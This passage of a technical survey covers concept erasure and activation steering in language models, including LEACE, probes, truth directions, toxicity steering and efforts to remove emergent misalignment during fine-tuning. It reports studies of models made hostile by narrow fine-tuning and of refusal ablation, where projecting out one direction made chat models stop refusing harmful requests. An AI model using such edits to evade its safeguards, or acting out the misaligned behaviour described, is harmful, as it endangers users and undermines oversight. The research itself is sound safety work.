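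Another approach fits one LEACE edit per task class and uses the predicted task label to choose which edit to apply. Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, did this while training an encoder that sends compressed images over a noisy channel. They refitted the edits every five epochs so that the encoder could not learn to represent the concept in a form the edits missed. On faces, with smiling as the task and gender as the concept, a neural network predicted gender with 54.8% accuracy, below the 58.0% achievable from the smile label alone.

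This isn't good evidence that nothing else leaks. An attacker given only the model's smile predictions reached 57.4%, while the attacker given all the edited features reached 54.8%. The model computes its smile predictions from those same features, so the second attacker evidently missed information that was available to it. Conditional leakage is therefore possible even when an attacker falls short of the label-only accuracy, as the X-rays showed, although beating that accuracy would prove it. Probing within each task group tests for conditional leakage directly.

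### Taking the difference within groups or pairs

The choice of edit depends first on which differences between groups are acceptable in downstream predictions. If a hiring score should have the same average for men and women, the overall δ is the right direction to remove, even though some task signal is lost with it. If the score may differ with qualifications but should not depend on gender among equally qualified people, the edit should instead remove the gender differences within qualification groups. This second edit needs both concept and task labels for each example, with enough examples in the smallest combination to estimate a direction, while the overall edit needs only concept labels.

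When some combinations of concept and task labels are rare, one can pool the groups by regressing activations on both labels together. This gives a weighted average of c₁ and c₀, with the most weight on groups that have many examples both with and without the concept. Projecting out this average is less noisy than removing c₁ and c₀ separately, and it removes just as much of the concept if the two are parallel. If they aren't, part of the concept remains in at least one group, and the separate probes should detect it.

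Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025), in *No Training Wheels*, computed the mean difference within one task class at a time, for example between landbirds on land and landbirds on water, and projected it out of a trained image classifier. Using the best layer's direction raised worst-group accuracy on the birds from 62.5% to about 76%. The classifier and evaluation differ from Pont and Garth's, so this isn't a direct comparison with LEACE, but the mixing of task and concept in δ would lead one to expect these opposite results. On a face dataset with gender as the task and age as the concept, removing the best single direction raised worst-group accuracy from 74.3% to between 76% and 80%, but removing a different direction at every layer lowered it to about 50%.

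For text, one can often write matched pairs. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) pairs "The Sun is a star" with "The Sun is a planet", so subtracting one activation from the other cancels the topic and sentence form. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) finds a direction for a language by pairing prompts with their translations, leaving out pairs whose lengths differ greatly. For questions with several true and false answers, *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) takes the difference within each question and averages over questions, so each question has equal weight.

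The average of the paired differences equals the difference between the two averages over the same texts. Pairing helps because each topic then occurs equally often with and without the concept, so β is zero for anything the pairs hold fixed. It also reduces estimation error, because variation shared by both members of a pair cancels out.

Paired inputs don't control for anything that changes along with the concept. Adding "not" to a sentence changes whether it is true, but it also makes the sentence negative and shifts the position of every later word. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a problem that matching inputs cannot fix. The models had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. On contradictory pairs, they nearly always answered "contradiction" when they were right and "entailment" when they were wrong, so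 the mean difference between successes and failures mostly captured a preference for one answer over the other. Separating correctness from that preference would require examples where "contradiction" is the wrong answer.

Sometimes the confounding topic has no labels. Xenos and colleagues tested a method that uses only concept labels to filter out variation shared between concepts. In their topic-skewed test, it restored the steering score to 0.543, close to the 0.583 they got by removing the known topic direction.

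Removing a direction computed from matched pairs does not guarantee that a linear probe will fail to predict the concept on ordinary data as a whole. The concept and the topic may still be associated there. If they are, the class averages still differ by β times the topic's signal after the projection, and a linear probe can use that difference to predict the concept. To prevent this too, the edit has to use δ from the ordinary data, which also removes some of the topic information.

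## From unreadable activations to changed behaviour

Researchers train a probe after the edit, so it can adapt to whatever information remains. The model's later layers are nonlinear, and their weights stay as they were before the edit, so they may fail to use information that any probe can find, or rely on information that no linear probe can use.

Finding out what a model uses therefore requires running it on the edited activations. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) describes a simple version of this test for models of brain recordings. The test runs the model up to a chosen layer and projects out the directions in which the activation covaries with a property, which for a binary concept is mean projection. The remaining layers then run unchanged, and the drop in task accuracy measures how much those layers depended on what the edit removed.

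### Readable is not the same as used

Suppose an activation stores the concept label twice, as (Z, Z), and a probe reads the first coordinate. Projecting out that coordinate leaves (0, Z), from which a new probe can still read the label perfectly. The model then fails at its task if its later layers read the first coordinate, and behaves as before if they read the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs the concept, because the activation still contains the label.

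*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses this example to explain results from small models trained to track a running state, such as the depth of nested brackets. On the bracket task, projecting out a probe's direction lowered the models' accuracy by close to a third, yet newly trained probes read the depth as well as before. By contrast, in a pretrained model that tracked whether a string contained an odd number of ones, deleting one direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%, but deleting all the directions that INLP found destroyed almost all of it. Across the two pretrained models Jiang studied, deleting the INLP directions removed 71% and 89% of relative accuracy, while deleting equally many random directions removed less than 3%.

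Mean projection avoids the problem in the two-coordinate example, where δ is (1, 1) and removing it deletes both copies. But mean projection can't delete copies stored at other token positions.

An edit can also change behaviour while leaving nonlinear information in place. In the earlier case with class covariances diag(9, 1) and diag(1, 1), a new nonlinear probe was right 68% of the time after mean projection. Suppose the model answers "concept present" whenever the second coordinate is positive. This rule was right 84% of the time before the edit, but is right only half the time afterwards, because the second coordinate is then symmetric around zero in both classes. If the model reads a concept linearly, nonlinear leakage may not matter for its behaviour, though it would still matter for privacy.

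The components of a model that feed a probe can differ from those that feed the model's output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced both sets. Switching off the components that fed only the output changed the generated answer every time but barely moved the probe's score. Switching off those that fed only the probe changed no answers in three of the four test settings and a quarter of the answers in the fourth.

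*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* found a similar mismatch in a model that estimates a galaxy's redshift, a proxy for its distance. One attention head, a unit that moves information between positions, was the best place to read how spatially extended a galaxy is. Switching it off changed the redshift estimates' R², the share of variance they explain, by less than 0.002, because the other eleven heads in that block carried much of the same information. A linear probe for dust on another head reached an R² of only 0.26, but switching that head off lowered the R² of the redshift estimates by 0.052, and by 0.108 for the dustiest galaxies. Choosing which head to edit by probe accuracy would therefore have missed the one with the larger effect on the estimates.

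A concept may also affect one output but not another. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), the part of the model that estimates a neutrino's direction produced the same estimate whether the researchers removed readable measures of data quality or imposed them.

Successfully changing a model's output doesn't show where the model stores a concept, either. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) searched for the best edits at 16 attention heads that earlier work had linked to truthfulness, then at 16 random heads, and found that the random heads worked about as well.

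### Why an accurate probe can find an unused direction

The difference between δ and the discriminant direction Σ⁻¹δ matters here too. Describe each activation by its principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. A least-squares probe with a penalty λ on its squared weights, fitted to n examples, gives each component the weight

$$\text{weight}=\frac{\text{covariance with the label}}{\text{variance}+\lambda/n}$$

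Without a penalty, a component that barely varies can receive a large weight. For example, a component with covariance 0.001 and variance 0.0001 gets a weight of 10, while one with covariance 1 and variance 4 gets 0.25. If λ/n is 1, the weights become about 0.001 and 0.2. As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances, which for a binary label form a vector in the direction of δ.

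Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested what this means for behaviour. They prompted Llama-2-7B with the names of people born in the twentieth century and asked it to complete the birth year. They then replaced the component of one person's activation along a chosen direction with another person's. If the model uses that direction, its predicted decade should move to the second person's. Without a swap, the typical error relative to the second person's decade was 3.7 decades. Swapping along the direction of an unpenalised probe left the error at 3.7. Using a probe with a well-chosen penalty reduced it to 2.7, close to the 2.5 for a direction trained directly on the outcomes of such swaps. The unpenalised direction was almost at right angles to the trained one.

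Testing the probe on new examples exposed the bad direction in Llama, but not in a small transformer trained on a synthetic task. In the small transformer, the unpenalised probe predicted new examples far better than the penalised one, but swapping along the unpenalised probe's direction still had almost no effect.

These results favour δ over an unpenalised probe's direction, but they don't show that δ is the direction the model uses. In Llama, results got worse again when the penalty was too large, so the best direction lay between the two extremes. Emneby and colleagues also chose the penalty by looking at the swaps, which requires access to the behaviour one wants to change.

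### How an erased concept can come back

Attention lets later layers collect information from unedited positions. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) corrupted some of the tokens in a model's input and traced how the model recovered. In early layers, the corrupted positions had the most influence on the answer, but in later layers the intact positions did. Disabling all eight attention heads in a single layer of a small model left its accuracy close to normal on average. The paper tested corrupted inputs rather than erased concepts, but an erased concept could also return through attention, and disabling the heads in one layer would probably not prevent it.

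In the astronomy model, information about spatial extent came back after one attention sub-layer, but erasing it still had an effect. The R² of a redshift probe at the end of the encoder fell by about 0.05, from 0.918 to 0.865, while a control eraser fitted to shuffled labels reduced it by only 0.011. The information that came back therefore did not fully replace what the edit removed. Concept scrubbing erases at every layer, which leaves fewer ways for the information to return, but it does more damage.

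A model that continues training with an eraser in place can adapt to it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found that the model rebuilt a linear representation of the erased feature if researchers rarely refitted the eraser, and kept using the feature in a form that no linear probe could read if they refitted it often.

Multiplication can hide a feature in this way. Let the feature s and an unrelated feature c each be 1 or −1 at random. If the activation contains the product s·c, its average is 0 for both values of s, so a linear probe can't recover s from it. A later layer that also has c can recover s by multiplying by c again, because s·c·c = s. This recovery requires a nonlinear layer after the edit. When only a linear output followed the edit, the model could not adapt, and its accuracy fell to chance after about 600 training steps.

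The recommended test compares the model's accuracy just after a fresh erasure with the best accuracy possible without the feature. If the model does better than that, it is still using the feature, whatever the probes show.

### The worst-case argument for adding δ

People who want to change a model's behaviour often add a multiple of δ instead of projecting it out. In an EleutherAI blog post, Nora Belrose, first author on *LEACE*, gave a theoretical reason for choosing δ when we don't know how the model reads the concept.

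Suppose a later part of the model computes a linear score w·X + b, with unknown weights w. Adding a times a unit vector u to the activation changes this score by a(w·u). We want a direction u that raises the score whatever w is, but this requires some assumption about w. Belrose makes the weak assumption that the score predicts the concept label with lower loss than the best constant guess. The loss can be any convex function, such as logistic loss, for which a higher score never increases the loss on inputs with the concept or reduces it on inputs without it.

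It follows that w·δ is positive. If it were zero or negative, inputs with the concept would score no higher on average than inputs without it.

1. Replace every score with its class average. By Jensen's inequality, the loss can't increase.
2. Replace both class averages with the overall average. This raises the score of inputs with the concept, or leaves it alone, and does the reverse for the others. Again the loss can't increase.

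Every input now has the same score, so the original reader did no better than a constant guess, which contradicts the assumption.

With logistic loss the converse also holds. Any weights with w·δ > 0 beat the constant guess if we scale them down enough and choose b well, so the possible readers fill the half of the space on δ's side. Adding δ raises every possible reader's score, while adding any other direction lowers the score of at least one. In the running example, a reader with weights (5, −1) is possible because its dot product with δ = (2, 2) is 8. Its dot product with the discriminant direction (1, 9) is −4, so adding that direction would lower this reader's score, even though it is the best direction for reading the concept.

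The guarantee covers the sign of the effect but not its size. It also applies to a reader with weights (1, −0.99), but adding all of δ raises that reader's score by only 0.02. If we knew w, adding w itself would have the largest effect for a given size of edit.

The labels don't have to match the model's own concept exactly. People may have mislabelled some statements as true, or the model may represent what most people believe instead of what is true. The argument still holds if the score that best predicts the model's own concept also predicts our labels better than a constant does. Otherwise, w·δ can be zero or negative, and adding δ may have no effect or push the model in the wrong direction. If the labels mostly track another property, such as the length of an answer, adding δ mainly changes the model's readouts of that property.

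Linearity is the more doubtful assumption. Adding δ raises a linear reader's score by the same amount for every input, but in a nonlinear network the effect depends on the input and can change sign.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared δ with a trained linear probe on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. The two methods detected concepts about equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.942 for δ and 0.940 for the probe. To measure steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently, and these were combined into one score. Adding δ scored 0.239 on average, and adding the probe's direction scored 0.098. This difference fits the argument for δ, but both methods scored well below asking for the concept in the prompt, which scored 0.894. Stronger steering always made the models follow instructions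 less well.

### When the same vector pushes inputs in opposite directions

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) measured how often adding δ has the wrong effect. Braun used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, such as whether to take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each set, Braun computed δ at layer 13 from 250 pairs of activations, each pair taken from the two answers to one question, and added it while the model answered 500 other questions.

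On average, the model became more likely to choose the intended answer, but on about a third of the questions it became less likely to. The share of questions with a decrease ranged from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst. A linear reader with a fixed δ could not produce both increases and decreases within one set, so the later layers do not behave like the reader in Belrose's theorem.

Two measurements of the activations predicted which sets would steer well. The first is how closely the pair differences align with their average, δ. In the sets that steered best, a typical pair difference was about twice as long as δ. In the worst sets it was more than four times as long, because the differences pointed in many directions and mostly cancelled out when averaged. The second is the gap between the class averages along δ, divided by the standard deviation within a class. Sets with closer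 alignment or a wider gap had larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

That gap, g, limits how much more damage mean projection can do than LEACE. A small g is therefore a reason for caution in both uses of δ, and checking g requires only the scores along one direction.

Better prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven ways of producing the training activations, including explicit instructions and worked examples. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, but with every method they shifted the model's answers the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of questions. Braun concludes that a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents some behaviours.

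That is plausible, but the study doesn't distinguish it from other explanations, such as later layers responding differently to the same shift. Braun also reports that the two classes separated fully along the discriminant direction even in a set that steered poorly. This doesn't show that a good linear direction exists, because the fit used only 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each. A linear classifier can almost always separate so few points in so many dimensions perfectly, even if their labels are random. The results also come from one layer of one model, and from choices between two answers rather than free text.

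### Erasing a distinction or choosing a side

Erasing toxicity and steering away from it move activations to different places. Suppose the component along δ averages 5 for toxic text and 3 for harmless text. Plain mean projection sets it to 0 for every input. The version that preserves the overall average sets it to 4 if the classes are equally common. Steering can subtract 2 from it for toxic inputs, which brings their average to 3. If the later layers produce harmless text when the component is near 3, only steering reliably moves toxic inputs there. After either projection, the output depends on how those layers respond to 0 or 4, which linear guardedness doesn't determine.

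A model may also need a distinction to behave well. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) projected out the mean difference between harmful and harmless instructions, and chat models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. The erasure worked as intended, but it removed a distinction that the models' refusals depended on. Models could also depend on the distinction between toxic and harmless text, which is why MiMiC moved toxic activations towards the harmless class instead of merging the two classes.

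### Transport maps against a single vector

Few studies compare how mean-difference edits and LEACE change a model's behaviour. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* compared LEACE with INLP using only probes. *MidSteer* did generate text after the edits, and found that LEACE did less damage to unrelated topics at high strengths.

The evidence on transport maps is better. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) tested the clustered map of Abdullaev and colleagues, which moves each input according to the clusters near it. Makarov used the map to steer Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, each with about 2 billion parameters, away from toxic text.

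At the default settings of the published code, with edits at every layer, Makarov found the clustered method statistically equivalent to adding the mean difference in all eight tests of toxicity and fluency. The margins were 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. The averages explain why. Each cluster of toxic activations has its own displacement, from its centre to a weighted average of the centres it is matched with. If we average these displacements in proportion to cluster size, the starting points average to the toxic mean and the end points to the harmless mean, so the average displacement is exactly the mean difference, however the clusters are matched. A clustered map can therefore differ from a single vector only if it treats some inputs differently from others, which it hardly did at the default settings.

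Makarov then built a map that does differ, with 32 clusters of individual tokens and most of the weight on the nearest ones. These are the shares of continuations that a classifier rated as toxic, for 3,000 fairly toxic prompts. Both edits act on one layer, at three times the ordinary strength.

| Model | Unsteered | Mean difference | Clustered map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15.5% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
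| Granite-3.1-2B | 20.5% | 4.3% | 1.0% |

The mean difference removed most of the toxicity, and the clustered map removed much of the rest. Average toxicity scores were 39% lower with the map than with the mean difference on Gemma, and 61% lower on Granite. At the ordinary strength, the two methods did not differ significantly. The map's advantage also appeared with two other classifiers on Granite, but with only one of them on Gemma.

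Both edits made the text less fluent. Adding the mean difference at triple strength raised median perplexity by 33% on Gemma and 36% on Granite, and the clustered map raised it somewhat more. But the mean difference would have needed an even higher strength to reach the map's low toxicity, and at equal toxicity the map's perplexity was 7% lower on Gemma and 12.5% lower on Granite. At triple strength, every edit also raised perplexity on harmless prompts, by 23% to 37%.

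Much of the improvement may come from using a better single vector rather than from treating tokens differently. Makarov also used the same clusters to build a map that pushed every token in nearly the same direction, slightly different from the mean difference. This map left about 30% less toxicity than the mean difference on both models, and on Gemma the two maps did not differ significantly. This is consistent with Belrose's theorem, which makes δ the safest choice for an unknown reader but allows another direction to work better for a particular model.

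An edit can also lower toxicity scores by breaking the model. When Makarov matched the clusters less sharply, the token-level map reduced the text to repeated fragments, which the classifier rated as less toxic. On Gemma, perplexity improved between double and triple strength as the text got worse, because short loops are easy to predict. A count of repeated four-word sequences revealed the failure.

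## Judging the guarantee for safety-relevant concepts

A developer who says an edit makes a model safer is predicting how the model will behave on unseen inputs, perhaps after other people have modified it. Linear guardedness is a much narrower property that concerns only linear probes on one set of activations and one set of labels.

For the guarantee to support a safety claim, the labels must capture the concept that matters, and the class averages must stay nearly equal on new inputs. The edit must also prevent nonlinear functions, including the model's own later layers, from extracting the concept, and it must withstand later fine-tuning and deliberate attempts to recover what it removed. The model's behaviour must also change as intended. Given enough examples, mean projection keeps the averages nearly equal on new inputs from the same population. The theorem doesn't cover the other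 requirements, so they need experimental evidence.

### Labels for truthfulness

Truthfulness shows how hard it is to get the labels right. Few people would want to erase it, but a direction for truth could help detect lies or steer a model away from them. Several groups have tested whether a direction computed from one kind of statement works on another.

Such a direction might capture only wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked this for directions that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. It trained a classifier on the words of the statements alone, without access to a model's activations. On most of the datasets the classifier did little better than guessing, so wording doesn't explain the published results. In one transfer test, however, a classifier trained on statements that one number is larger than another got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because the same pairs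 of numbers now had the opposite answer. The published mean-difference probe got only 7% of these statements right on Llama-2-13B, and 55% on the larger Llama-2-70B. In the smaller model, a direction computed from truth labels had apparently captured whether the first number was larger.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found a similar reversal with negation. Probes for simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated versions of the same statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false negated statements above true ones. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

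A reversal in the sign of the mean difference δ ruins a lie detector but does less harm to an eraser, because projecting out δ and projecting out −δ are the same edit. Suppose the mean difference between true and false statements is d for ordinary statements and −d for negated ones. An eraser fitted only to ordinary statements equalises the averages for both kinds. In an even mixture of the two, the differences cancel, so δ is zero and mean projection has nothing to remove. The mixture already counts as linearly guarded, yet anyone who can tell whether a statement is negated can still read its truth. The more varied dataset therefore makes the edit worse, unless one computes the difference separately for each kind of statement.

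Unrelated directions are harder to erase. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probes for truthfulness on seven datasets and found their directions largely at right angles. Suppose seven mean differences have the same length and are exactly at right angles to one another. Pooling the datasets in equal, balanced parts gives their average, and projecting that out leaves √(1 − 1/7), or 93%, of the length of each. Erasing them all would require projecting out seven directions, with labelled examples for each.

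Other results are more favourable. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth. Probes trained on sycophantic lies did not transfer to those types. Nor did probes trained on "expectation-inverted" lying, where the prompt reverses the usual expectation of a truthful answer. These had an AUROC of only about 0.28. But a probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements also work on logical combinations and question answering if the model is capable enough, but warns that the probes may be detecting widely held beliefs rather than truth.

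These papers disagree about whether training on a mixture solves the transfer problem, but they use different models and datasets, so both could be right. But a direction that detects truth in every dataset may not remove it from every dataset. In the example with seven datasets, the average difference separates true from false statements in each dataset by 38% of the length of that dataset's own difference. That is enough for an accurate probe if the scatter is small, but projecting out the average difference still leaves 93% of the length of each dataset's own difference.

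Using the covariance matrix does not always help when the inputs change. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob, to see whether the activations still showed the correct answer. The average AUROC was 0.72 for the mean difference, 0.70 for logistic regression and 0.67 for the discriminant direction, compared with 0.59 for the model's own answers. On addition problems, the mean difference scored 0.72 and the discriminant direction 0.55, but on judging whether one sentence follows from another, the mean difference scored 0.83 and the discriminant direction 0.89. The discriminant direction is the best linear probe only while the covariance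 stays as it was in the fitting data, and a change of context can easily alter it.

### How much one misalignment direction carries

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on code with hidden security flaws could make it give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Many researchers have since looked for a direction behind it, often by subtracting the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones.

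The two sets of answers may differ in more than alignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes such a direction from 50 pairs of answers and notes that it may also encode content or style. The paper therefore uses the direction to trace which parts of a model contribute to it, not as a direct measure of misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, kept the content fixed by having a model read the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences over four subject areas gave a small shared subspace, about 18% of which still overlapped with a subspace for writing style.

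Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested a single direction most directly, in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, after which 21.4% of its answers to eight unrelated questions were both coherent and misaligned. Projecting out the mean difference in a band of layers roughly halved this, to 9.8%, without making the answers less coherent. Removing a random direction left it at about 22%. When they projected out the mean difference at every layer, only 3.1% of answers were misaligned, but fewer were coherent.

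It was also specific to that model. Removing a direction computed from a model trained on insecure code did not reduce the misalignment that came from medical advice. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.27 after whitening, which is fairly close to orthogonal. For two other training sets, on risky financial advice and extreme sports, whitening lowered the cosine from 0.57 to 0.04. Most of the apparent similarity came from high-variance directions that have little to do with misalignment specifically.

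Even a cosine of 0.57 would not be enough for erasure, because projecting out one direction would leave 82% of the other's length. Retraining causes a milder version of the same problem. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the fine-tuning on insecure code with different random seeds, the directions from different runs had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so between 54% and 66% of one run's mean difference would remain after an edit fitted to another run. Collecting more answers from the first model wouldn't help, since sampling error was already small, so the edit has to be refitted for each model.

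Steering with a related concept can also reduce misalignment without eliminating it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) took an honesty vector from Llama-3.3-70B and used it to steer a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to 24.2% with one steering method and 20.8% with another. About half of the misalignment remained, even though the steered model scored well above the original model on a test of honesty.

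### Repairing hallucinations by transport

Covariances could affect a model's behaviour because its later layers process activations nonlinearly. They affected probe results when Avitan and colleagues tested safety-relevant labels. After a covariance correction, probes could barely detect sycophancy but could still detect a safety annotation.

Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *From Suppression to Repair*, compared several edits on models that describe pictures and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. They used 5,000 images, each with one accurate description and one that contained invented objects. To find a low-dimensional subspace for the edits, they took the main directions of the activations for the inaccurate descriptions and removed whatever lay along the main directions for the accurate ones. Within this subspace, they deleted all the components, shifted the mean activation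 to that of the accurate descriptions, or applied the optimal transport map between normal distributions, which matches the covariance as well as the mean.

These are the results for the model LLaVA-1.5. BLEU-1 measures how many words a caption shares with captions written by people, so higher is better.

| Edit | Captions with an invented object | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 0.174 |
| Delete the subspace | 37.8% | 0.190 |
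| Match averages | 32.0% | 0.214 |
| Match averages and covariances | 29.2% | 0.227 |

Shifting the average achieved 87% of the total reduction, and matching covariances added the rest. The second gain is less certain. Every score in the comparison is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests 500 captions per test. If so, matching covariances changed the result for 14 captions, about one standard error for the difference between two independent samples. Caption quality and the score on a general benchmark also improved, so the gain may well be real.

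The choice of subspace mattered more. With the same transport map in a random subspace, 51.6% of captions still contained an invented object, which is no better than with no edit. The comparison also doesn't test ordinary mean projection, because the deletion removed every direction in the subspace, not just the mean difference.

The full method scales each correction by how much the activation resembles activations from inaccurate descriptions. On the three models Zhao and colleagues tested, it reduced the share of captions with invented objects by 14% to 47%. That is a worthwhile improvement for an edit that needs no retraining, but 29% to 40% of captions still contained something that wasn't in the picture.

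### Holding a direction out of fine-tuning

One can also try to stop a model from acquiring the trait during fine-tuning, rather than editing the finished model. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, projects unwanted directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning. The finished model then runs without the projection.

The projection changes what the model can learn. Let X′ = PX be the edited activation at some layer, where P is mean projection, and let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to X′. Because P is symmetric, the gradient with respect to X is Pg. Its component along δ is proportional to

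δ·(Pg) = (Pδ)·g = 0.

Training therefore puts no direct pressure on the earlier layers to change the activation along δ. Once the projection is removed, that component should be close to its value before fine-tuning, apart from side effects of other changes. But the model can still learn the same trait along other directions.

Drake and Eberstadt tested this with a single mean-difference direction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of all the weights. After ordinary training, 4.75% of the model's answers were misaligned. Projecting out the direction during training reduced this to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% for a random direction. The model still kept most of the narrow skill of writing insecure code, since 8.0% of the code it wrote after training was insecure, compared with 10.4% for the random direction. Each figure comes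 from one training run.

Changing the training prompts worked even better. When the prompts presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had asked for, none of the 800 test answers was misaligned. But the share of insecure code also fell from 27.8% to 9.7%, so the change blocked some of the narrow skill.

Nadaf projected out a subspace instead of one direction, at three layers of Qwen2.5-14B during fine-tuning on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice in the training data, with adherence to that task falling from 90% to zero. Giving reckless advice on one subject may itself be part of the trait, so the experiment doesn't show whether the projection removed misalignment or more generally kept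 the model from learning to play a bad character.

The same projection was less effective when applied after fine-tuning, removing only 36% of the misalignment (confidence interval 17% to 52%).

Subtracting a direction during training is not a substitute for projecting it out, because training can compensate for the subtraction. If the edit subtracts s from the component along δ, and the training loss is lowest when the later layers receive a component of c, training will push the original component up to c + s. Once the subtraction stops, the later layers receive c + s, which is more of the trait than they would have received without the edit. Drake and Eberstadt saw this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model. Steering it away from the misalignment direction while it learned from bad medical advice raised the share of misaligned answers from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three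 runs. Steering along random directions gave 15.5% to 19.4%.

### Editing the gradients instead

A projection on activations may also delete something the task needs. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, left the activations alone and edited the gradients of the weights. Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way. For each trained matrix it finds the largest singular component of the weight change, a matrix uvᵀ that reads the input along v and writes the output along u. Training then starts again from the original model, and at each step GRASP subtracts from the gradient G its component along uvᵀ:

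$$G' = G-\langle G,\,uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top$$

GRASP needs no labels. The researchers compared it with a version that uses labelled data to compute its direction, which is the mean difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers. These are the results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on insecure code. The task score is the share of test problems on which the model wrote vulnerable code, which the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The score was 39.9% before fine-tuning.

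| Training | Misaligned answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Mean difference, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Mean difference, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The mean difference looked effective after one epoch, but the model had also learned less of the task by then. After the second epoch, the model had caught up on the task and showed most of the misalignment. GRASP kept misalignment at zero through a third epoch. GRASP removes one direction per matrix, but a model has many matrices, and a smaller model that was also tested had 196.

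GRASP relies on the unwanted trait contributing more, and more consistently, to the weights than any single part of the task. That is plausible for insecure code, which covers many kinds of flaw. If the task is simple and uniform, the largest component could represent the task instead, and someone would still have to inspect it to decide which it represents.

Nadaf also tried projecting directions out of the weight gradients, but 26.6% of answers were still misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the projection. This is probably because Nadaf's directions came from activations, while fine-tuning changed the weights mostly along other directions. GRASP takes its directions from the weight change itself. A mean difference in activations gives a direction that can be used to detect a trait, but training may produce the trait by changing the weights along other directions.

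Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also compared where to intervene in a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, using directions found in the same way. Projecting the directions out of the activations during training reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 1.3%, and GRASP reduced them to 0.5%. Projecting them out of the finished model's activations reduced misaligned answers to 0.3%, but the model then declined to answer 65 of 800 questions, and its score for following its training on medical questions fell from 2.28 to 1.18 out of 5. GRASP left that score unchanged.

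### When a removed trait returns

Further training can make the guarantee stop applying, even with the projection still in place. If training changes the mean difference from δ to δ′, a projection fitted earlier leaves the part of δ′ perpendicular to δ. The second epoch of training with the mean difference is an example.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, studied how a trait returns when training continues against a fixed constraint. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a combination of a few of its many thousands of features. They selected 20 features that made an aligned model misaligned when added and a misaligned model more aligned when subtracted. During fine-tuning, they penalized the model only when one of these features went further in the harmful direction than it did in the original model.

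After one epoch, this reduced misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B by an average of 93% across six kinds of harmful training data. Performance on the narrow task fell by only about 4% in relative terms. This is better evidence than Nadaf's that a model can learn to give bad advice on one subject without becoming misaligned on others.

With more epochs, the misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. To find out how, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model while the retrained model generated its answers. This eliminated the misalignment, so the trait was still passing through that layer, along features outside the chosen 20. A new search at the same layer found some of these features, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower. INLP has the same difficulty, since removing some directions can leave others that carry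 the concept, but here the trait shifted to other features during training.

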